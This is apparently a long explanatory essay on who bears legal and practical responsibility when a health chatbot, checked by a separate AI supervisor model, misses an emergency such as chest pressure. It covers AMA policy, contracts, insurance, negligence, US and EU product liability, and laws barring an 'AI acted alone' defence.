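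In a hospital, a senior trainee may check a junior's work overnight while the physician in charge is at home. The physician can rely on the senior trainee partly because the trainee also owes the patient a duty. A supervisor model takes the senior trainee's place but owes no duty to anyone, so the trainee's share of the duties has to go to the people who choose the model, instruct it, answer its alerts and review its work. If nobody assigns those duties before launch, each of these people can reasonably believe that someone else has them.

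### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published its own division of duties on 29 October 2026. The AMA presents the framework as a call for clear accountability that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that it covers decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The framework gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA mainly argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control.

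Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party agrees to pay for claims made against another. Suppose the man with chest pressure sues the supervisor model's developer because its model approved the antacid reply. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify that developer, it pays the developer's legal fees and any damages, even though it could not have fixed the model. Many malpractice policies exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract, so the clinic's insurer might refuse to cover these costs.

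Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that in November the AMA added demands for legislation that would give physicians legal protection, require AI companies to carry insurance, and make those companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. One of the AMA's examples is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to verify.

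The AMA's proposed protection covers physicians who use a product as intended, and the developer usually defines the intended use. If the instructions require a clinician to verify every output, a physician who approves drafts as fast as the clinic expects may not be using the product as intended. A legislature that adopted the proposal would have to address this, because developers could otherwise remove the protection by adding such a requirement to the manual.

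#### Keeping the decision without all the liability

The AMA also wants physicians to stay in charge. In August it and the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit, published a framework under which humans must remain in the loop, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The society's *Defining the Physician’s Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* lists clinical judgement and trust through human connection among the physician's lasting responsibilities under the framework. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's chief medical information officer, says in an AMA article on governance that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". In November the association adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, according to its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The policy conflicts with the bills in Iowa and Idaho to license AI medical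 services.

The AMA has a separate governance framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little direction (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Under this framework, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*), much as trainees do in hospitals. AMA policy also says that how strict oversight is should depend on factors including the risk of harm, the level of automation and the conditions of deployment. A supervisor model that works alone at night would therefore need more oversight than the same model with a nurse reading every draft.

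A hospital lawyer might object that physicians can't claim the final decision and then refuse liability for it. The AMA has a fair reply if liability follows control. A physician who had the patient's own words and enough time should be accountable for a poor decision, and a developer should be accountable for a model that withheld or distorted what the physician needed. The AMA's reply is much weaker if physicians are also protected from liability when they had good information and didn't read it.

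According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy also requires AI tools to be part of a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician". This is hard to apply to chatbots, because the man with chest pressure has no treating physician on duty at ten at night. Either the policy rules out such a chatbot, or "direction" can include standing instructions that a physician wrote in advance. The second reading is reasonable, since nurses already work under standing orders, but the clinic then needs the name of the physician who wrote the chatbot's instructions.

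### Hospitals, developers and patients

The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would shift costs from its members to other people. Many health systems are also in a "standoff" with the leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents and control them, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems and technology companies. He says hospitals worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and Tanner quotes him as saying that they are "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses. The labs might describe the dispute differently.

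Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Neither hospitals nor developers can do this monitoring alone, because only the developer knows when the model changed and only the hospital has records of whether the patient had a heart attack two days later. A sensible contract requires the hospital to supply outcomes and the developer to supply version histories. Even by AdvaMed's standard, a chatbot that handles chest pain is risky enough to justify this work.

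Developers can reasonably argue against unlimited liability because the clinic chooses the threshold and the night staffing. A company that makes only the base model may not know that a clinic uses it to answer questions about chest pain.

Some developers do accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review, says it has for years advocated and practised developer liability for autonomous AI. The AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component* describes an older AMA policy that agrees, under which developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for harm arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. But a chatbot that answers any health question is much harder to insure than a system that examines photographs for one disease, whose maker can estimate the cost of its limited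 set of errors. Doctronic has still obtained malpractice insurance for its chatbot, and Anderson thinks this may be a sign that technology companies will accept shared liability for more autonomous uses.

Patients need someone to compensate them and someone to explain what happened, and they have the least information. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in the news digest Medical Brief, said that patients may struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. The other parties may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability in ways the patient can't see. The override records that Public Citizen wants from Doctronic would help with some of these problems. From a patient's point of view, protecting physicians is acceptable only if compulsory insurance is introduced at the same time. Otherwise,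 a patient could lose the claim against the doctor and be left with a successful claim against a company that has no money to pay it.

### All the blame on one person, or on nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. Many physicians fear being put in this position.

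One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators thought the valve was shut because an indicator light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had been sent power to open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. A clinic's dashboard could mislead in the same way if it marked an alert as "delivered" when the message had only left the server.

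Clinicians could be blamed for a health chatbot's errors even when they had little or no chance to catch them. A nurse might have 80 seconds per alert after a clinic lowers its alert threshold without hiring more staff, and a physician's name can appear on a Doctronic prescription renewal they never read. An essay on KevinMD (2026), a site for clinicians' writing, warns physicians that "the algorithm will not sit beside you in court".

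There are good replies to Elish's worry, but they are strongest in court. The nurse may be the only person who could have noticed the chest pressure in time, and a nurse with no responsibility has less reason to look. Courts also consider what a competent nurse would have done in the same situation, given the same 80 seconds, and an employer's insurance usually covers an employee's mistakes. But a nurse who is legally blameless can still go through an investigation, lose a job or stop trusting their own judgement. Immunity would not fix the cause either. The nurse needs a shorter queue and the power to stop the service, and someone senior has to be accountable for providing both.

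The opposite worry is that many layers leave nobody responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. In the chest-pressure case, the chatbot's developer can point to the supervisor model, whose developer can point to its good results on other chatbots. The clinic can say it bought two reputable products, and the nurse never received an alert. Each statement might be true, and each party might have acted fairly reasonably, because nobody was assigned to check whether the two models missed the same errors.

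Michelle Mello of Stanford, who worked on the same report as Cohen, said that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues, according to Medical Brief. She may be right, but courts decide after the injury, and only between parties that can afford to appear. UC Davis professor Martin Hilbert, whom Bettelheim also quotes, says that different parties are responsible in different cases. That is true, but it is of little use to a clinic that must decide who answers an alert. A clinic can do more about the problem than a court can because, before launch, it can make someone responsible for each layer and for the gaps between layers.

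Both worries lead to the same test, which is that nobody should be accountable for a layer they cannot inspect, change or stop. Inspecting a model means seeing its inputs and outputs and being able to test it, since nobody can yet fully explain its behavior from its internal workings. An owner can have any of these powers through a contract, such as one that requires the developer to correct a fault within two days. If an owner lacks one of the three powers, the clinic should either provide it or choose another owner.

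### Assigning the owners

The AMA has a governance toolkit for health systems, described in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, that starts with executive accountability and then moves through policy, evaluating vendors, oversight and readiness for launch. That order makes sense for a chatbot, because a safety committee without an executive's support can't delay a launch. A clinic could proceed as follows:

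1. The chief executive appoints a senior clinician who can refuse the launch.
2. That clinician takes the map of the layers and writes a named person beside each one, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
3. Each owner demonstrates the three powers on the live system. A medical director who believes the clinic can switch off the supervisor model should do it once.
4. The clinic gives each owner the evidence for their layer, and the owner either accepts the layer in writing or states what is missing.
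5. A lawyer and the insurers check who would pay if each layer failed.
6. Staff send an invented message about chest pressure at ten at night and follow it to the person who is supposed to act.

The table shows how a hypothetical clinic might assign clinical responsibility if it bought its chatbot and supervisor model from different companies. A real clinic would list a person's name as well as the job title in each row.

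| Layer | Owner | Powers | Evidence the owner must see | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and its base model | Clinical safety lead at the chatbot's developer | Reads logs, changes instructions, freezes or withdraws a version | Missed emergencies by symptom, for each version | Chatbot's developer |
| Supervisor model and its base model | Clinical safety lead at the supervisor model's developer | Reads logs, changes instructions, freezes or withdraws a version | Conditional miss rate for heart symptoms on this chatbot's replies | Supervisor model's developer |
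| The pairing of the two models | Clinic's medical director | Orders a retest, rejects the pair, switches off the service | Errors that both models missed; notice of every update | Clinic, unless a developer concealed a fault or an update |
| Threshold and fixed triggers | Clinic's medical director | Sets and changes them, refuses the launch | Calibration, expected alerts and missed patients | Clinic |
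| Staffing for alerts | Director of nursing | Adds staff, limits the queue, closes the service at night | Alerts per nurse, slowest responses, results of planted cases | Clinic |
| One alert | Nurse on duty | Calls the patient, sends an ambulance, stops the service | The patient's own message, the draft and the medication list | Clinic, whose policy covers the nurse |
| Random sample of unflagged conversations | A clinician outside the alert team | Reads any conversation, changes the sampling plan, suspends the service | The conversations, without the supervisor model's verdicts | Clinic |
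| The whole service | Chief executive | Ends contracts, withdraws the chatbot | A monthly summary, and every serious error at once | Clinic |

A clinic is most likely to leave out the row that assigns responsibility for how the two models work together. Each developer can vouch for its own model, but only the clinic decided to pair them. If the medical director saw that the supervisor model missed 73% of the chatbot's errors and launched anyway, the clinic should be accountable. If the miss rate was 5% at launch and the supervisor model's developer raised it with an unannounced update, that developer should be accountable.

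The nurse's row is deliberately narrow. A nurse answers only for alerts they opened with the patient's message in front of them. The director of nursing, who can add staff or close the service, answers for the 90 others in the queue. If someone else controls the budget for extra staff, the director fails the test, and the chief executive has to take over responsibility for those alerts or release the money.

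The test is harder to apply to the base models, because the clinic usually has no contract with the companies that made them and the chatbot's developer can't retrain them. But the developer can still test each version, refuse an update or move to another model, which is enough control to be accountable for the layer. If the base model's maker can replace it without notice, the developer doesn't have those powers and shouldn't promise the clinic that it does.

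### Insurance and contract terms

The last column shows which company should ultimately bear the cost. Patients shouldn't have to work this out, so it makes sense for the clinic to pay a valid claim first and then recover the money from the developer at fault. This is fair to the clinic because it can stop the whole service. But it will recover only what the contract and the developer's finances allow.

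Suppose a claim settles for $2 million and the supervisor model caused the error. The contract limits the developer's payment to one year's fees, $150,000, and the clinic's malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim. Even if the clinic collects both in full, it must pay the remaining $850,000 itself. A limit based on fees doesn't reflect the harm a missed heart attack can cause, so the clinic should ask for a limit at least as high as the developer's insurance coverage.

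The developer's insurance may also have to cover claims from many clinics. One bad update can affect every customer in the same week, whereas a negligent physician harms only their own patients. If a developer has $10 million of cover for the year and 40 clinics each have a $1 million claim from that update, the insurance covers a quarter of the total. A clinic therefore can't judge whether the $10 million shown on a certificate is enough without knowing how many customers share it.

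Many malpractice policies are "claims-made", which means they pay only if the policy is in force when the claim arrives. A patient may sue two years after the conversation, when the clinic has changed developers and the old developer has cancelled its policy. The clinic should require the developer to keep its cover, or buy an extension, for as long as patients can still sue. The clinic should also ask its insurer to confirm in writing that its own policy covers advice that no clinician read.

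The contract with each developer should include:

- access to the logs, instructions and test results that the owners in the table need
- notice before any update, time to repeat the tests, and the right to stay on the old version meanwhile
- the right to switch off the product immediately, without a penalty
- indemnification that follows the layers, so that each party pays for faults in what it controls
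- no duty on the clinic or its staff to pay for claims caused by the developer's own model
- proof of insurance every year, including the total limit and the exclusions.

A common contract clause leaves final medical decisions to doctors. In an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence contained such a clause, according to Bettelheim. The clause may be accurate for a tool that a cardiologist consults, but in a contract for a chatbot that answers patients at night, it would assign the decision to a doctor who isn't there. The clinic should remove the clause or have a clinician approve every reply before the patient reads it.

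## Deciding which legal claims reach which layer

A contract can settle how the clinic and its developers share the cost of a claim, but the man with chest pressure never signed it. Whom he can sue depends on negligence and product liability law. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a health chatbot supervised by another AI model. The closest rulings concern an airline's refund policy, a companion chatbot and heart-screening software, so lawyers have to argue from those and from much older cases.

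The rules differ between countries and between US states. The table gives the usual requirements.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that reasonable care would probably have prevented | Clinicians, the clinic, developers |
| Employer's liability | An employee's negligence at work | The employer, usually the clinic |
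| Negligent undertaking | The defendant took on a protective task and did it carelessly, and this added to the danger, breached a duty taken over from someone else, or let down someone who relied on it | The supervisor model's developer, sometimes the clinic |
| Design defect (US) | In many states, that a practical and safer design would have prevented the harm | Developers, some component makers |
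| Failure to warn (US) | A danger the developer knew or should have known about, and harm that a proper warning would have prevented | Developers |
| Defective product (EU) | A defect, harm and a link between them, though a court may presume the defect or the link | Manufacturers, component makers, importers, and a clinic that puts its own name on the product |

### Negligence by a clinician or a clinic

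In US malpractice cases, the standard of care for a clinician is largely what competent colleagues would have done, and expert witnesses describe it to the court. Suppose the supervisor model had sent the chest-pressure conversation to the night nurse marked "low priority", and the nurse closed it without reading the man's message. The label is an excuse only if a competent nurse would have relied on it, which depends partly on what the clinic told its staff. A nurse who has heard only that the model is 90% accurate has a better excuse than one who knows that it misses 73% of the chatbot's errors.

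A nurse who never received an alert has done nothing wrong. The physician who wrote the chatbot's instructions may not be liable either, because physicians normally owe a duty of care only to their own patients, and a court may not count someone who only messaged a chatbot as one. The more checking a clinic hands to models, the less likely it is that any clinician made a mistake the patient can sue over.

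However, the clinic has its own duty. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost part of his leg after staff failed to act on signs that a plaster cast was cutting off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could have found that it had too few trained nurses who could recognise the problem. Many states now expect hospitals to carefully choose and monitor their staff and equipment. By the same reasoning, a clinic could be negligent if it never tested the supervisor model on its own chatbot's errors, ignored a rising miss rate or left alerts unattended.

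A supervisor model helps the clinic show that it took precautions, but the test results also show what the clinic knew. Skipping the tests would not protect it, because a court can ask what a reasonable clinic would have found out. Official permission does not rule out liability either. Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, a law firm's analysis of the Doctronic agreement, describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

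#### Would a better supervisor model have helped this patient?

Even if the clinic was careless, the patient has to prove that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, which usually means a chance above 50%. Suppose the clinic's supervisor model misses 73% of the chatbot's errors, and a careful clinic would have bought one that misses 20%. If the clinic's model also misses every error the better one misses, the better one would have caught 53 of every 73 errors that got past the clinic's model, or about 73%, so the patient can probably prove this step.

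If the best available model misses 40%, it would have caught 33 of the 73, or 45%. The patient could then lose even though the clinic chose its model carelessly. If the best model's misses were independent of those of the clinic's model, it would have caught 60% of the 73. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how strongly the failures of competing supervisor models correlate, as well as on how strongly the supervisor's failures correlate with the chatbot's.

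The patient must also show that he would have called the ambulance and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm. If those chances were 90% and 80%, the 73% falls to about 52%. Courts seldom multiply probabilities like this, and the patient can offer better evidence than an average by having an expert run the alternative model on his own conversation. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%.

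### Why employer's liability does not fit software

An employer pays for harm that its staff cause through negligence at work, even if the employer did everything right. If the night nurse carelessly dismisses an alert, the patient has to prove only the nurse's negligence to hold the clinic liable.

That rule applies only when an employee was negligent. Software is not an employee, and it can't be negligent because it owes nobody a duty. The patient therefore has to show that the people who built, chose or ran the models were careless, or that a product was defective. It isn't enough to prove that no competent nurse would have sent the antacid reply.

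This can leave patients worse off when a chatbot replaces a person. A clinic pays for a triage nurse's careless mistake even if the nurse was well trained and well supervised, but it may owe nothing if a carefully tested chatbot makes the same mistake. Courts or legislatures could extend the rule to software that does an employee's job, and there is a good argument for that, since the clinic gets the same benefit from the work. But it would be a new rule, and a clinic can't know in advance whether its courts will adopt it. Escalation makes the gap smaller, because once a conversation reaches a nurse, the ordinary rule covers whatever the nurse does with it.

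*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a patient can win without a ruling on whether a chatbot resembles an employee. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

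### When a company takes on the job of monitoring

A company that has never dealt with a patient usually has no duty to protect them from someone else's mistakes. Negligent undertaking is an exception. Many US courts follow section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under it, someone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary to protect other people must perform it with reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the injured person, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them.

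The developer of a supervisor model could fall under this rule. If the clinic's nurses used to read every draft and stopped because the supervisor model was checking them, the clinic relied on the developer, and the patient was harmed as a result. The argument is weaker if nobody had ever read the drafts, since the model did not replace any other safeguard.

The duty also covers only the job the developer took on. A company that sells a filter for suicidal messages has not agreed to look for heart attacks, but one that advertises "safety checks on every conversation" may have. The developer would probably reply that it sold the clinic a product and performed no service for anyone. That reply is convincing if the clinic installs and runs the software itself, but much less so if the developer hosts the model, monitors its performance and updates it every month.

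Adding a supervisor model adds little to the legal duty of a clinic that advises its own patients, because the clinic already owes them reasonable care. The risk is greater for a company that runs a general wellness chatbot and has no patients. It may take on a new duty if it promises users that a person or system is watching for emergencies.

### Could it be negligent to have no supervisor model?

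In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. Working radios would have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

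Medical malpractice law gives common practice more weight. Once most comparable clinics use supervisor models, a clinic without one would have to explain why. A court that followed Hand could find a clinic negligent for lacking one before most comparable clinics had one. In a later case, Hand proposed requiring a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

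In the example with 10,000 conversations, the supervisor model with correlated errors caught 54 of the chatbot's errors and raised 854 false alarms. Reviewing all 908 alerts at five minutes each takes about 76 hours, or $7,600 at an illustrative $100 an hour. If one in 100 of the caught errors would otherwise have led to an injury costing $200,000, the alerts prevent an expected $108,000 of harm. Unless the supervisor software is very expensive, leaving it out would be hard to defend, even though it misses most errors.

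The calculation assumes that reviewers act on every justified alert. It also doesn't show that a supervisor model is the right precaution. A fixed rule for chest symptoms or closing the chatbot at night might prevent more harm for less money. Even if every clinic buys the same ineffective supervisor model, that common practice would not be a complete defence under Hand's reasoning.

### Product liability in the United States

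Most US courts treat hospitals as service providers, so product liability claims usually reach the developers and not the clinic. The patient first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, and courts have long been reluctant to treat information, such as the advice in a book, as a product.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, without deciding whether the defendants were liable. The case was brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. A patient would similarly need to present the antacid reply as the result of a design that let such replies through.

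#### Design defects and the safer alternative

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The alternative to a chatbot sold without supervision could be the same chatbot with a gate. If a supervisor model receives only the draft reply, the alternative could be one that also receives the patient's message. California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

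Some alternative designs are easier to argue for than others. A patient who argues that the supervisor should have run on another company's base model would have only mixed evidence that this reduces shared errors. An argument that the supervisor was missing inputs has much better support from Ghafouri's tests, which compared judges with and without the full record.

The alternative must also be safer overall, so showing that it would have caught this one error is not enough. A lower threshold might have stopped the antacid reply, but in the illustrative service with 100,000 conversations a day, it helped 41 fewer patients once reviewers began to overlook alerts. A developer could defend a higher threshold with figures like these if it had measured them. If the clinic chose the threshold, the developer can also argue that its product allowed a safer setting.

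#### Warnings when no physician stands between

A developer must warn of dangers it knows or should know about. For a supervisor model, a useful warning would be that nobody has tested it on heart symptoms, or that its miss rate is much higher for chatbots that share its base model. The patient also has to prove the warning would have changed something, for example that the clinic would have kept a nurse on duty.

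The learned-intermediary rule, which most US states follow, lets manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices warn the physician instead of the patient. It makes sense because the physician knows the patient, can weigh the danger and can pass the warning on. Nobody did any of this for the man who messaged the chatbot at ten in the evening. The clinic's medical director may have read the developer's manual but did not assess his symptoms. Courts have already declined to apply the rule to some mass vaccination programmes, where patients received a vaccine without a physician's individual assessment.

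A supervisor model can't take the physician's place under this rule because it has no professional duty to weigh the risks for a patient. Doctronic could plausibly invoke the rule while a physician reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Once physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals, and only afterwards, the argument no longer works for the rest. A developer would then have to warn patients directly, and small print saying "not medical advice" is a poor substitute for a design that refers patients who report chest pressure to a human.

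#### The base model's maker

A company that supplies the base model is in a similar position to one that supplies engine parts. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

A general language model that underestimates the seriousness of chest pressure may not be defective as a component, because its maker did not design it for triage. If the same base model runs both the chatbot and the supervisor, the patient could argue that the danger comes from using it twice, but someone other than the maker normally made that decision. The maker is more exposed to liability if its engineers recommended the pairing or helped tune both models, especially if they knew that the two would miss the same errors. In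 *Garcia*, the judge also let the claim against Google go ahead on the theory that Google had helped build its models into the chatbot.

A patient who can't hold the base model's maker liable can still sue the company that combined the parts. If the clinic bought the two products and connected them, no developer designed the combination, so the patient must prove that the clinic was negligent.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

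European patients will soon find it easier to bring claims against developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed the date.) Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the new ones. A clinic that has used a chatbot since 2025 should therefore record when the developer replaces the chatbot's base model.

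#### Software and advice

The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, according to its recitals (the explanatory part of the text). The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Developers can argue that a chatbot's advice is information, which is still not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare the antacid reply to the newspaper's advice, but the comparison is weak. A newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, whereas the chatbot produces its advice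 by running, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Courts have not yet settled where information ends and a product begins.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and two of those listed in Article 7 are especially relevant to supervised chatbots. The first is the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product, so the developer of a supervisor model can't ignore which chatbot the model will check. The second is any failure of a product to prevent damage when that is its purpose, as with the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals.

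A supervisor model in a health chatbot is meant to catch unsafe replies, so if it lets the antacid reply through, that failure counts against it even though another company's model wrote the reply. One miss does not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect the supervisor to catch every unsafe reply. But courts also look at how a company presents its product, so a developer that advertises near-perfect detection makes misses harder to defend. A developer also cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its possible failures in the manual.

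Developers have some defences. A manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Since studies of shared errors were published in 2025 and 2026, a developer would struggle to use this defence for a supervisor model that it had never tested with the chatbot. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if its own update caused the defect.

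#### Which companies the patient can claim against

If the chatbot's developer builds another company's supervisor model into the chatbot, the patient can claim against both companies for a defect in the supervisor. The supervisor's developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the instructions the chatbot's developer gave it. The maker of a base model is in the same position as any other component maker.

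If the clinic instead buys the supervisor model separately and connects it, the chatbot's developer does not become responsible for the supervisor merely by offering a technical connection or recommending certain brands. The patient can then claim against each developer for its own product.

A clinic is normally a user of these products, not their manufacturer. It can become a manufacturer by presenting itself as one, for example by putting its own name on the chatbot, or by making a substantial modification that the original manufacturer doesn't control and then offering the result to patients. Moving the threshold within a range the developer provided probably isn't a substantial modification, but replacing the supervisor's instructions so that it checks symptoms it was never designed for might be.

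When several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it afterwards. If a nurse also ignored an alert, the developer still owes the patient the same amount, although the patient's own fault can reduce it. A contract can't limit the patient's claim either, so a cap such as the $200 one in Doctronic's terms of service would have no effect.

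#### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. This could include test results, update histories and the supervisor model's verdict on the conversation. The court can require the developer to make this material easy to understand, but must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

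The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

The second covers a product that lacks the logging the law requires. If the patient proves a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

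A further presumption applies if technical complexity would still make the case excessively difficult for the patient to prove after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Two models that check each other make the case more complex, which strengthens the patient's request for the presumption. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and would most obviously try to do so with a good test of the supervisor model on this chatbot's errors.

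#### Which countries are ready

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

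Germany's parliament then passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria had published a draft for consultation, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Under general EU law, a patient in a country that is late in implementing a directive can't rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. For a while, a claim over the same kind of missed emergency could be much easier in Budapest than in Vienna.

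National laws will still differ in some ways. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that a patient must face, which might conflict with the directive.

#### The abandoned law on negligence

The directive does little for a patient who complains that the clinic failed to monitor its alerts, because that is a negligence claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in such claims. It dropped the proposal in February 2025, according to Lexis+. National negligence law therefore still governs claims against clinics, and a European patient may find it easier to sue a developer than the clinic.

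### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is uncertain whether it covers a chatbot that patients use online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states. A developer could therefore face different rules in Belfast and London.

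Negligence law in Britain works much as it does in the United States. A court asks whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Employers are also liable for their staff's negligence, but software does not count as an employee in either country.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316 stops defendants in any civil case from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It is a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument.

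Under the law, the patient must still prove every element of negligence or product liability. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, in the California Civil Code, addresses this by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

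Under that wording, the clinic can't plead that either model caused the harm autonomously, because it used both. The chatbot's developer neither built nor used the other company's supervisor model, so it might try to blame that model. But a model can't legally be at fault, so the developer would have to show that the company that built it, or the clinic that chose it, was at fault.

Under section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code, in the chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking a consumer protection law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule applies only to laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, which makes it much narrower than news summaries of "AI liability" laws might suggest. It would stop a company from blaming its chatbot for a false claim about a subscription,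 but it does not govern a malpractice suit over a missed heart attack. The chapter leaves other legal remedies intact. Utah enacted the rule in 2024, replaced it in 2025 and amended it in 2026, so older articles may cite section numbers that no longer apply.

Utah's definition of generative AI also covers only systems that converse with consumers and work with limited or no human oversight. A supervisor model that never talks to patients may fall outside this definition. Adding one would not remove the chatbot from the definition, though, because only human oversight counts.

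*Moffatt* is the best-known ruling on the subject, but it is a limited precedent. Jake Moffatt relied on the chatbot's statement that travellers could apply for a bereavement fare after their flight. The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which is his description of the argument and may not be the airline's own wording. He called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

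Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada decision came from a tribunal, not a court. It does not bind courts in Canada or anywhere else. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so the case does not show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

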